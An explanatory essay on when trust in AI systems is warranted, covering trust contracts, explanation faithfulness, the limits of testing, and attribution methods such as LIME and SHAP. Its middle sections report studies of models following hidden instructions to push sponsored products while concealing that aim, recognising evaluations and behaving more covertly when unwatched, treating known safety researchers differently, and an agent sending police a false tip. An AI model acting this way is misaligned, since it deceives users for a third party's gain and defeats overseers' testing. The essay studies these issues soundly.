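# Inspecting AI reasoning to check whether trust in it is warranted

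## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be warranted?

A person's trust in an AI system is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes that trust. Whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether they have good reason to, though everyday speech conflates the two. For example, one person may trust a poor system because its website looks professional, while another may distrust a good one after reading a negative news story. A survey asking both how much they trust the system would record their attitudes but not show whether the system is trustworthy.

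The difference matters more as people take advice on money, health and law from AI assistants, because they usually cannot see why an assistant gave the answer it did. But a user can ask the assistant for its reasons, some products display part of the working, and a specialist with enough access can examine the numbers inside the program. How well these methods can establish whether trust is warranted depends on what warranted trust requires and on what kind of machine produces the answers.

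### How a language model produces an answer

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Given some text, a language model computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary) is to come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs.

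In each run, the model turns the tokens into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which recombines the numbers using a large set of fixed values called weights. The developer sets the weights in training, first by having the model predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, then by adjusting it towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They differ with every input, and the input affects the answer only through them. No engineer decided what each activation should represent, and nobody can tell just by looking at one whether it represents, for example, an interest rate.

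The input usually contains more than the user's question. The company that runs an assistant normally puts its own instructions before the question, in a system prompt that the user does not see. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also write out their working before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is sometimes much longer than the answer. The model generates it token by token, like all its output, then computes the answer from an input that now includes it. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, but it may not mention everything else that does, because some influences can act through the model's activations without being put into words.

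### Trusting a system to keep a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise account of warranted trust. It starts from a basic definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. Vulnerability means that something could go wrong and that A would mind if it did. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score is vulnerable because a wrong score may end in a default. Someone who asks a program a trivial question to which they already know the answer is not vulnerable, so on this account an experiment that uses such questions does not measure trust.

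The belief must also be about something specific that the user trusts the system to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. A contract can concern accuracy, privacy, or equal treatment of applicants of different races, and the same system may fulfill one contract but not another. Whether it fulfills a contract can also depend on context. For example, a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may fail on unusual ones.

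Trust that a system's answers are correct can depend on knowing where it succeeds and fails, as well as on its overall accuracy. In one of their examples, with figures invented here, a program sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks and gets half of them right, no better than chance. A loan officer then learns from an explanation of how the program works that it is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the officer can now trust it with salaried applicants.

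A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. By this definition, trustworthiness is a property of the system, but Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that other researchers use the word for the user's perception. If trustworthiness were a perception, a user could hardly be mistaken about it, and the question of whether trust is warranted would not arise.

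Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it, and Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test this. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, then handicap it, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A polished interface, for example, can produce unwarranted trust. Well-funded teams tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so the two are correlated. But if users trust a system because of its interface, they would trust it just as much if someone crippled the model. Their trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good and never fails them. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and warranted distrust is the desirable outcome when a system cannot fulfil a contract.

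The test is incomplete if it covers only one kind of change, because people may respond to that kind and miss another. A user would soon stop trusting an assistant that began to write gibberish, but might never notice that it had begun to favour an advertiser. An experiment that only made the assistant less accurate would make her trust look more warranted than it is.

Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, define appropriate trust as a match between how trustworthy the user believes a system to be and how trustworthy it is. They add that this match need not rest on evidence, and mention a shopper who trusts an online store because of its attractive design. If the store happens to be trustworthy, the shopper's trust is appropriate, but it would no longer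 be appropriate if the store became untrustworthy and kept the same design.

Appropriate reliance, by contrast, concerns what people do. The definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Suppose a user knows that an assistant is right four times in five, so her trust matches its reliability. If she follows every answer, she will still go wrong one time in five, because knowing the average does not help her identify the wrong answers. Experimenters can count how often people accept incorrect advice or reject correct advice, whereas whether trust is warranted depends on what the user would have thought if the system had been different.

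### Where warranted trust can come from

Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources, the system's reasoning and its behaviour. Intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor because she cites respectable studies. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its output, and that process has to fit what the user already believes about good reasoning on the matter. Simplicity is not enough, because a layperson may be able to follow a short decision tree on a specialist question but have no idea whether its criteria are the right ones. The user doesn't need to follow every step, though. Just learning that a text classifier ignores the number of commas may help a good deal.

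Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's verdict, a record of performance in real use, or a set of test cases with known answers. With all three, the user is trusting the evaluation. For that trust to be warranted, the cases in the evaluation must resemble the ones the user will bring, and a system that cannot keep the contract must fail.

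### Competence and alignment

A system may break a contract because it is unable to keep it or because it is working towards something else. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) at Google and Google DeepMind distinguish trust in competence (the assistant has the skills for the job) from trust in alignment (it serves the user's values and interests). They apply the same distinction to developers, since a very able company may want things that its users do not. In one of their examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Such an assistant might be extremely competent, and more competence would only make it better at selling her those companies' services.

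Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer out of their definition because, they argue, it is trust between people and their causal test does not apply to it. But they also hold that a developer's intent is reflected in which contracts the system can keep, so a commercial motive that reaches the model as an instruction matters under both accounts.

Manzini and colleagues use a different standard, calling trust justified when it is reasonable given the user's evidence. A user can have excellent evidence and still be wrong about a system, or be right about it without any evidence. Warranted trust requires a link from the system to the user, which evidence normally provides.

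Some philosophers reject talk of trust in AI altogether. *Keep Trusting* recounts that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. On this view, trust responds to another's motives, and machines have none, so people can at most rely on them. Manzini and colleagues argue in reply that AI systems are too unpredictable for us to describe people as merely relying on them, and that people can trust a system through trusting those who built or tested it. The choice of word matters little for checking a system, because the user stands to lose the same money either way.

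### Two savings accounts

A woman has $10,000 to put away for a year and asks an AI assistant which of two accounts to open. Account A pays 4.1% for the whole year. Account B pays 4.6% for six months and 2.5% after that. The company that runs the assistant takes a fee from B's bank and has asked the assistant, in its system prompt, to favour B. The assistant recommends B, giving B's higher opening rate as its reason.

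Ignoring compounding, A would earn her $410 and B $355. She expects the assistant to advise her in her interest, and it has broken that contract. This is a failure of alignment, though the assistant's arithmetic may be flawless.

If the terms were different and B were the better account, the recommendation would be right and she would profit. Her trust would still be unwarranted, because the assistant would have recommended B even if it were worse, and would have recommended A if A's bank had paid the fee. If the assistant instead ignores the hidden line and chooses on merit, it is trustworthy. But her trust is still unwarranted if it rests on the confident tone of the reply, because she would have trusted the compromised version just as much.

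For her trust to be warranted, something that depends on how the assistant actually chooses has to reach her. Little of it does.

| Fact | What it bears on | Can she see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rates and terms of both accounts | Whether this answer is right | Yes, on the banks' own pages |
| The hidden line and the fee behind it | The company's alignment with her | Only if the company discloses them |
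| Whether the answer would change if the other bank paid | Whether the assistant keeps the contract | No, she cannot edit the system prompt |
| How often the assistant picks the better account with the hidden line in place | The same, judged from behaviour | No, she has one answer |
| Whether the reason given is what produced the choice | The same, judged from reasoning | No |

She can verify the answer using the one fact she can check, and after that she hardly needs to trust the assistant. A tester could measure how often the assistant chooses well, but the test would have to include the hidden line, because a model that picks the better account under a neutral system prompt may not do so under this one.

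### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The assistant's reason, that B has the higher opening rate, is plausible and also true, but it is unfaithful if the hidden line produced the answer. Somebody with access could test this by deleting the line and asking again several times. If the assistant now names A, the line was a cause and the explanation left it out. A faithful explanation would have mentioned that the company prefers B. That would have been less persuasive but more useful to the user, because it would have given her warranted distrust.

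(Writers on language models also call an output faithful when it sticks to the text the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing the two.)

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes language models' explanations of themselves plausible by default, with no matching pressure towards faithfulness. This fits what training rewards, because a grader can judge how well a reason reads but cannot see whether it played any part in the answer. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly either, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

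### Hidden instructions in experiments

The savings accounts are invented, but researchers have tried the same arrangement with flights. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models a system prompt that suggested but did not require that they favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so a user who knows only that she is talking to an AI knows very little about how likely it is to recommend the sponsored flight. On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%), so a test run with one kind of customer could mislead another. These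 results are not evidence that any company hides such an instruction in its product.

Users may not notice when an assistant is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some from an ordinary search page and some with the help of an assistant. When the search page placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When the experimenters told the assistant to promote those titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% reported any sense of bias. When they also told the assistant to conceal its aim, 40.7% picked a sponsored title and 14.6% reported any sense of bias. The study was not designed to measure whether trust was warranted, but it comes close to the manipulation test because the experimenters changed the assistant's alignment. Most users did not detect the change, so their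 trust probably did not respond to it. The stakes were low, since most participants accepted a dollar in place of their book, and people might look harder for bias when choosing where to put their savings.

A user can guard against this without learning about the model's reasoning. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, but had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. The request replaces a contract to advise in the user's interest, which she cannot check, with a contract to list prices and terms, which she can. The paper also simulated a user in financial distress, whom a table would help less. The two OpenAI models brought up payday lenders to that user in all 200 trials, and a table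 comparing the lenders' charges would not show that she should avoid them all.

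## Why inspect the reasoning when the results can be tested?

If an assistant has a long record of good results, users might not need to know how it reasons, even on questions that a comparison table can't settle. Such a record would support what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, and testing a system is usually easier than working out what happens inside it.

### The case for a tested record

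Doctors have long judged treatments by their results, even when no one could explain how the treatments worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

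London adds that medical theories are often wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory can still do harm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported around 1990, is a well-known example. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Anyone could have inspected this reasoning before the trial and found it sensible, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

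London worries that hospitals will give up accuracy to get explanations. If an opaque program misses five tumours in every hundred and a readable one misses ten, the readable program's clarity does not help the five additional patients whose tumours it misses. He would rather regulators restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been shown to perform accurately.

Juan Durán and his co-authors support this view with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight because it is usually right, even though they can't explain how it works. Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Besides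 test scores, their evidence of reliability includes expert judgement, the history of similar methods, and checks that the software does what its designers intended and that its results survive small changes in the assumptions. Durán and Jongsma also hold that a justified result doesn't settle what a doctor should do with it.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* by studying methods of explanation. They argue that being explainable does not make a system trustworthy, since explanations can mislead. They also argue that a system can be trustworthy without being explainable, because a tool needs no justification of its own as long as its use is justified.

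The generality problem, an old philosophical objection to reliabilism, matters here because any one answer is the product of many processes at once. The advice about the two savings accounts is an answer from this assistant, an answer about savings, and an answer about savings given while one bank is paying a fee. The assistant might be right 98% of the time in the first category, 95% in the second and 40% in the third. To know which figure applies to her, the user has to know that the fee affects the answer, which is already knowledge about how the assistant works.

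### Models that people can read

A program can score well on tests and still contain a dangerous rule, as a case from the 1990s shows. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One program, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Sending these patients home because of the rule would have denied them that care.

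*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a neural network that made the most accurate predictions but that the team decided not to use on patients. It had probably learned, as another model had, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it might have contained other mistaken rules that nobody had spotted. More testing on the same hospital records would not have helped, because asthmatics in those records did survive more often, so the mistaken rule would have improved the network's test scores.

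The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should make models for such decisions readable from the start, and she denies that this usually reduces accuracy. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A defendant can check whether the court has his age right. He can also object to the rule about young men, which he could hardly do if it were part of a formula he had never seen.

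Rudin also criticizes the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

London and Rudin disagree mostly about how often accuracy and readability conflict, and the answer varies with the task. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior offences. Even there, a readable rule still has to be tested, because reading it doesn't show whether the people it flags go on to offend. Today's widely used assistants are far more complex than such a rule. They run on billions of weights, and Mattioli and colleagues note that even for an accurate interpretable model, a complete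 explanation would usually be more than a person could understand. Someone choosing a savings account with an assistant's help therefore can't currently switch to a readable model, as Rudin recommends. She can rely on the assistant's track record or on the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin distrusts.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester puts 3,000 independent questions to an assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

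(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such series of n tests.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
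| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, and the test results aren't enough to determine which. For example, a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

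Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the task. Few people would mind 1,000 clumsy translations in a million, but many would mind 1,000 payments to the wrong account. In aircraft, the usual target for catastrophic faults is less than one in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take around three billion hours of faultless running, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such reliability for flight software. Aviation authorities also require evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code, which is a form of inspection.

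The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, and the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, she has in effect run only 100 tests. Her upper bound is then about 3%, thirty times higher than 3,000 independent tests would give.

The tests must also resemble real use. If people in financial distress account for 1% of an assistant's uses, and it gives them harmful advice a fifth of the time, it will fail 2,000 times in a million uses. A test set without such users will miss these failures, however large it is. Wording alone can also have a large effect. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, the phrasing of the question accounted for 26–37% of the variation in responses, and the choice of model for only 10–18%. AISI warns that evaluations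 built on a narrow set of synthetic questions will mislead.

Real use could supply millions of cases of the right kind. But it adds to the record only if somebody notices the failures, and most people whom the assistant steered in the e-book experiment reported no bias. London's comparison with drugs is weaker here, because a drug trial can count deaths and aspirin stays the same from year to year. A company can change an assistant's model or system prompt overnight, and the old record then describes a different product.

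### When a model can tell who is asking

A record is also misleading if the system behaves differently when tested. Until regulators exposed it in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

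When evaluators tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter people's political views, it told them it thought they were testing it, according to Anthropic technical documentation reported by Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a broader study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

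A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that looked for this effect by editing models' written reasoning. Models acted covertly more often when researchers removed passages remarking that they were in a test, and less often when researchers inserted such passages. The effect was only partial, and the speaker did not know why. One of his guesses was that deleting the remark leaves whatever produced it in place.

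*User Awareness in Frontier Models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, shows that the identity of the person asking can matter too. The researchers told Claude that it was working for one of 280 people. Seventy were well-known figures in AI, many of them safety researchers, and another 70 had the same employers but invented names. The rest were celebrities from other fields and invented members of the public. They gave Claude the person's email address and a short note of their name and background, much as Anthropic's coding tool would. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

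The average effects were small. Facing well-known AI figures instead of members of the public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned more often before answering, by 10 points on the borderline requests. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so recognising the person had an effect beyond that of recognising the employer.

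Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people named, and they think training produced the behaviour by accident.

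They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two reported lower confidence to her, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed this in some of the older ones. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63%. The shift in behaviour persisted even where the mentions had mostly disappeared. In a separate run with Claude's reasoning switched off, most of the drop in confidence remained, so the effect cannot depend only on the written reasoning.

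This evidence is limited. The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, and the researchers expanded only the tasks where a small pilot had found an effect. Pilots with objective questions found none. For Claude Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the user. When they repeated the experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th by size of effect. Even so, a famous safety researcher who tests a model herself may end up measuring how it treats famous safety researchers, and with newer models the reasoning may not reveal this.

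Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both views appear in Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Sampling real use would at least remove the gap between test and use. But Steinhardt's objection is serious for any failure too harmful to wait for, and his study shows that a model may treat two real users differently.

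### When one action fits several aims

A record of what a system did may not reveal its aim, because the same act can serve very different aims. If an assistant recommends account B, the sponsor's product, and B is the better account, the assistant could be trying to help the customer or to earn the sponsor's fee. A thousand more such cases would not show which. A tester who suspects that the assistant is trying to earn the fee can make B the worse account and see whether the assistant still recommends it. But she can test only for aims she has thought of, and a model with that aim may still recommend the better account if it recognises the test.

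(An aim here is just whatever result the system's computation works towards. Nothing in the argument requires a model to have feelings or wishes.)

A system's aims matter because they predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. The tip would read the same whether the agent thought the department was part of a simulation or knew it was real and deceived it anyway. If it made that mistake, the agent would need a better way of recognising real people. Knowingly deceiving real police would be a far more worrying fault to repair, and would give the developer reason to reconsider everything else the agent was allowed to do.

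O'Keefe and Winter wrote their Lawfare article after a summer in which AI agents from several developers had broken into outside systems. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. One way to scrutinise a model is to read its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training rewards the final output directly but affects the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may contain signs of an intent to misbehave that training has removed from the output.

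An AI system's reasoning could be useful evidence in criminal cases, because many crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* describes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an autonomous system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability because a prosecutor may be unable to prove the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. Reading the system's reasoning would not by itself prove either, since the state of mind that counts belongs to people at the company. But it might show whether the false statements came from an instruction someone there had written.

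Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would put less weight on what happens inside the machine. They argue that legal intent has never simply described inner mental states. Courts infer it from conduct or attribute it to a company because somebody has to answer for the act, and they can treat an AI system's conduct as that of the people it acts for. This approach works well for deciding who should pay, but it is less help to a developer who has to predict whether the agent will do the same thing next week. Courts infer intent from conduct fairly well because people know a great deal about other people, and nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month.

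### Which contracts a record can support

A track record is enough when somebody eventually learns the right answer, the tests resemble real use, and the user can tolerate any failure rate the tests can't rule out. The record must also describe the version in use, and the system must behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. A program that reads scans can meet all these conditions. A later biopsy shows whether it was right, a hospital can test it on its own patients, and doctors already work with a known rate of error. London's argument holds for such a program, and a hospital that rejected a more accurate one because it was harder to explain would harm patients. The pneumonia case shows that the test must also measure what will happen once people act on the predictions.

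Contracts about whose interest a system serves are harder to test. A contract such as "advise me well whoever is paying" covers hidden conditions that a tester may not think to reproduce. Swapping the sponsor between banks and counting the recommendations would still provide excellent evidence. That might be enough for an ordinary savings account, but a customer depositing her life's savings could reasonably want more evidence.

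A record of good results is weakest as evidence for a contract such as "never misuse this access, even when no one is watching", given to an agent that can move money or run commands on a company's servers. Even one breach may be unacceptable, but ruling it out could take millions of tests, and the agent may recognise them as tests. Even imperfect evidence about how the agent chooses its actions would therefore be useful, provided its errors differed from those of the tests.

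## How do methods that explain a single output work, and are they faithful?

The most widely used methods for explaining an AI system's decisions relate a single output to its input. Some produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Others identify a change to the input that would have altered the output. Researchers built these methods mainly for programs that return a number or a category, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, so a loan application illustrates them better than a chatbot's advice. If the methods are faithful, they could expose a bad rule that good test results hide, such as the asthma rule.

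### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave simply around a single case, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. To explain how a program classified a message, LIME makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random and runs the program on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the program's outputs by adding up a weight for each word present. If f(z) is the program's output for a copy z and g(z) is the formula's prediction, LIME looks for the formula that minimises

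Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The formula may use only a few words, so that a person can read it, and the weights of those words are the explanation. LIME never looks inside the program.

In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would have failed on posts from elsewhere, but its test accuracy did not reveal this.

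Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a program labels sepia photographs "retro", listing the patches that mattered cannot explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. Some programs also change their behaviour so sharply between similar cases that no simple formula fits, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the formula to a sample introduces its own uncertainty, which a user who sees only the final weights may overlook.

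### Dividing up a loan score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs join the calculation one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. Since the credit can depend on who joined earlier, the Shapley value of an input is its average credit over every possible order:

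φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the score when the program has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such sets, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a bank's program scores applicants from 0 to 1 using income and debt. For one applicant, the score is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone, and 0.8 with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, income first or debt first, and each order has a weight of one half.

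| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income gets 0.4 and debt gets 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Both are positive because her income and her low debt both raised the output.

Suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.85, so it turns her down. She cannot tell from these figures whether to earn more or pay off debt, or how much of either would be enough. She also cannot tell how the program combines the two inputs. A different program might score her at 0.2 with neither input, 0.6 with her income alone, 0.4 with her debt alone, and 0.8 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt. But if her debt were unknown, the first program would score her at 0.5 and the second at 0.6.

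The figures also depend on how SHAP leaves out an input. Most programs cannot run with a blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. If the bank compared her with richer applicants, SHAP would show her income counting less in her favor, even though neither she nor the program had changed. Many versions also treat the inputs as independent, so they may combine one person's small salary with another's enormous mortgage.

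Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, a missing input must contribute nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. This is a good argument that SHAP divides an applicant's score fairly, but it doesn't establish that SHAP can show a rejected applicant how to raise her score.

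### Gradient maps

People who have a neural network's weights can also compute its gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each input would change the output. Colouring each pixel of an input picture by its gradient produces a saliency map, which is supposed to show which parts of the picture the output depended on.

Raw gradients are often noisy. They can also be close to zero for the very features that convinced the network, because once it is certain, a slightly clearer beak makes no difference. A method called SmoothGrad deals with the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with the vanishing gradients. It starts from a baseline such as a black picture, moves in small steps to the real one, and averages the gradient along the way:

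score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient of pixel i between b and x

where x is the picture and b the baseline. Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The paper acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network uses.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

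The rejected applicant would learn more from a sentence such as "with $2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this kind to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Here, the method searches for the altered application x′ closest to the real one, x, among those that score at least 0.85.

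Anyone who can run the program can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the altered application. This makes it easy to ensure that the explanation is true, but it can still leave out a great deal. Suppose the program also lowers the scores of people who live in poor districts. Paying off $2,000 might be enough to overcome that penalty, and the applicant would not learn of the penalty from the explanation. A bank with several true counterfactuals to choose from could give the applicant the least embarrassing one.

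"Closest" also needs a definition, because somebody has to decide whether $2,000 less debt is a smaller change than $1,500 more income. The closest change may be impossible, such as being five years younger. Some later methods offer several different counterfactuals so people can choose one they can act on.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

For some years, researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye, and a map seemed right if it highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a better test, which replaces the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

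The plain gradient maps changed, and so did those of GradCAM, a method that produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which makes sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a neural network. With integrated gradients, the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer became unrelated to the original map almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so someone looking at the map could easily have thought it was still sound.

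In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. A map that looks equally convincing whether or not the network has learned anything useful gives the user no reason to trust the network.

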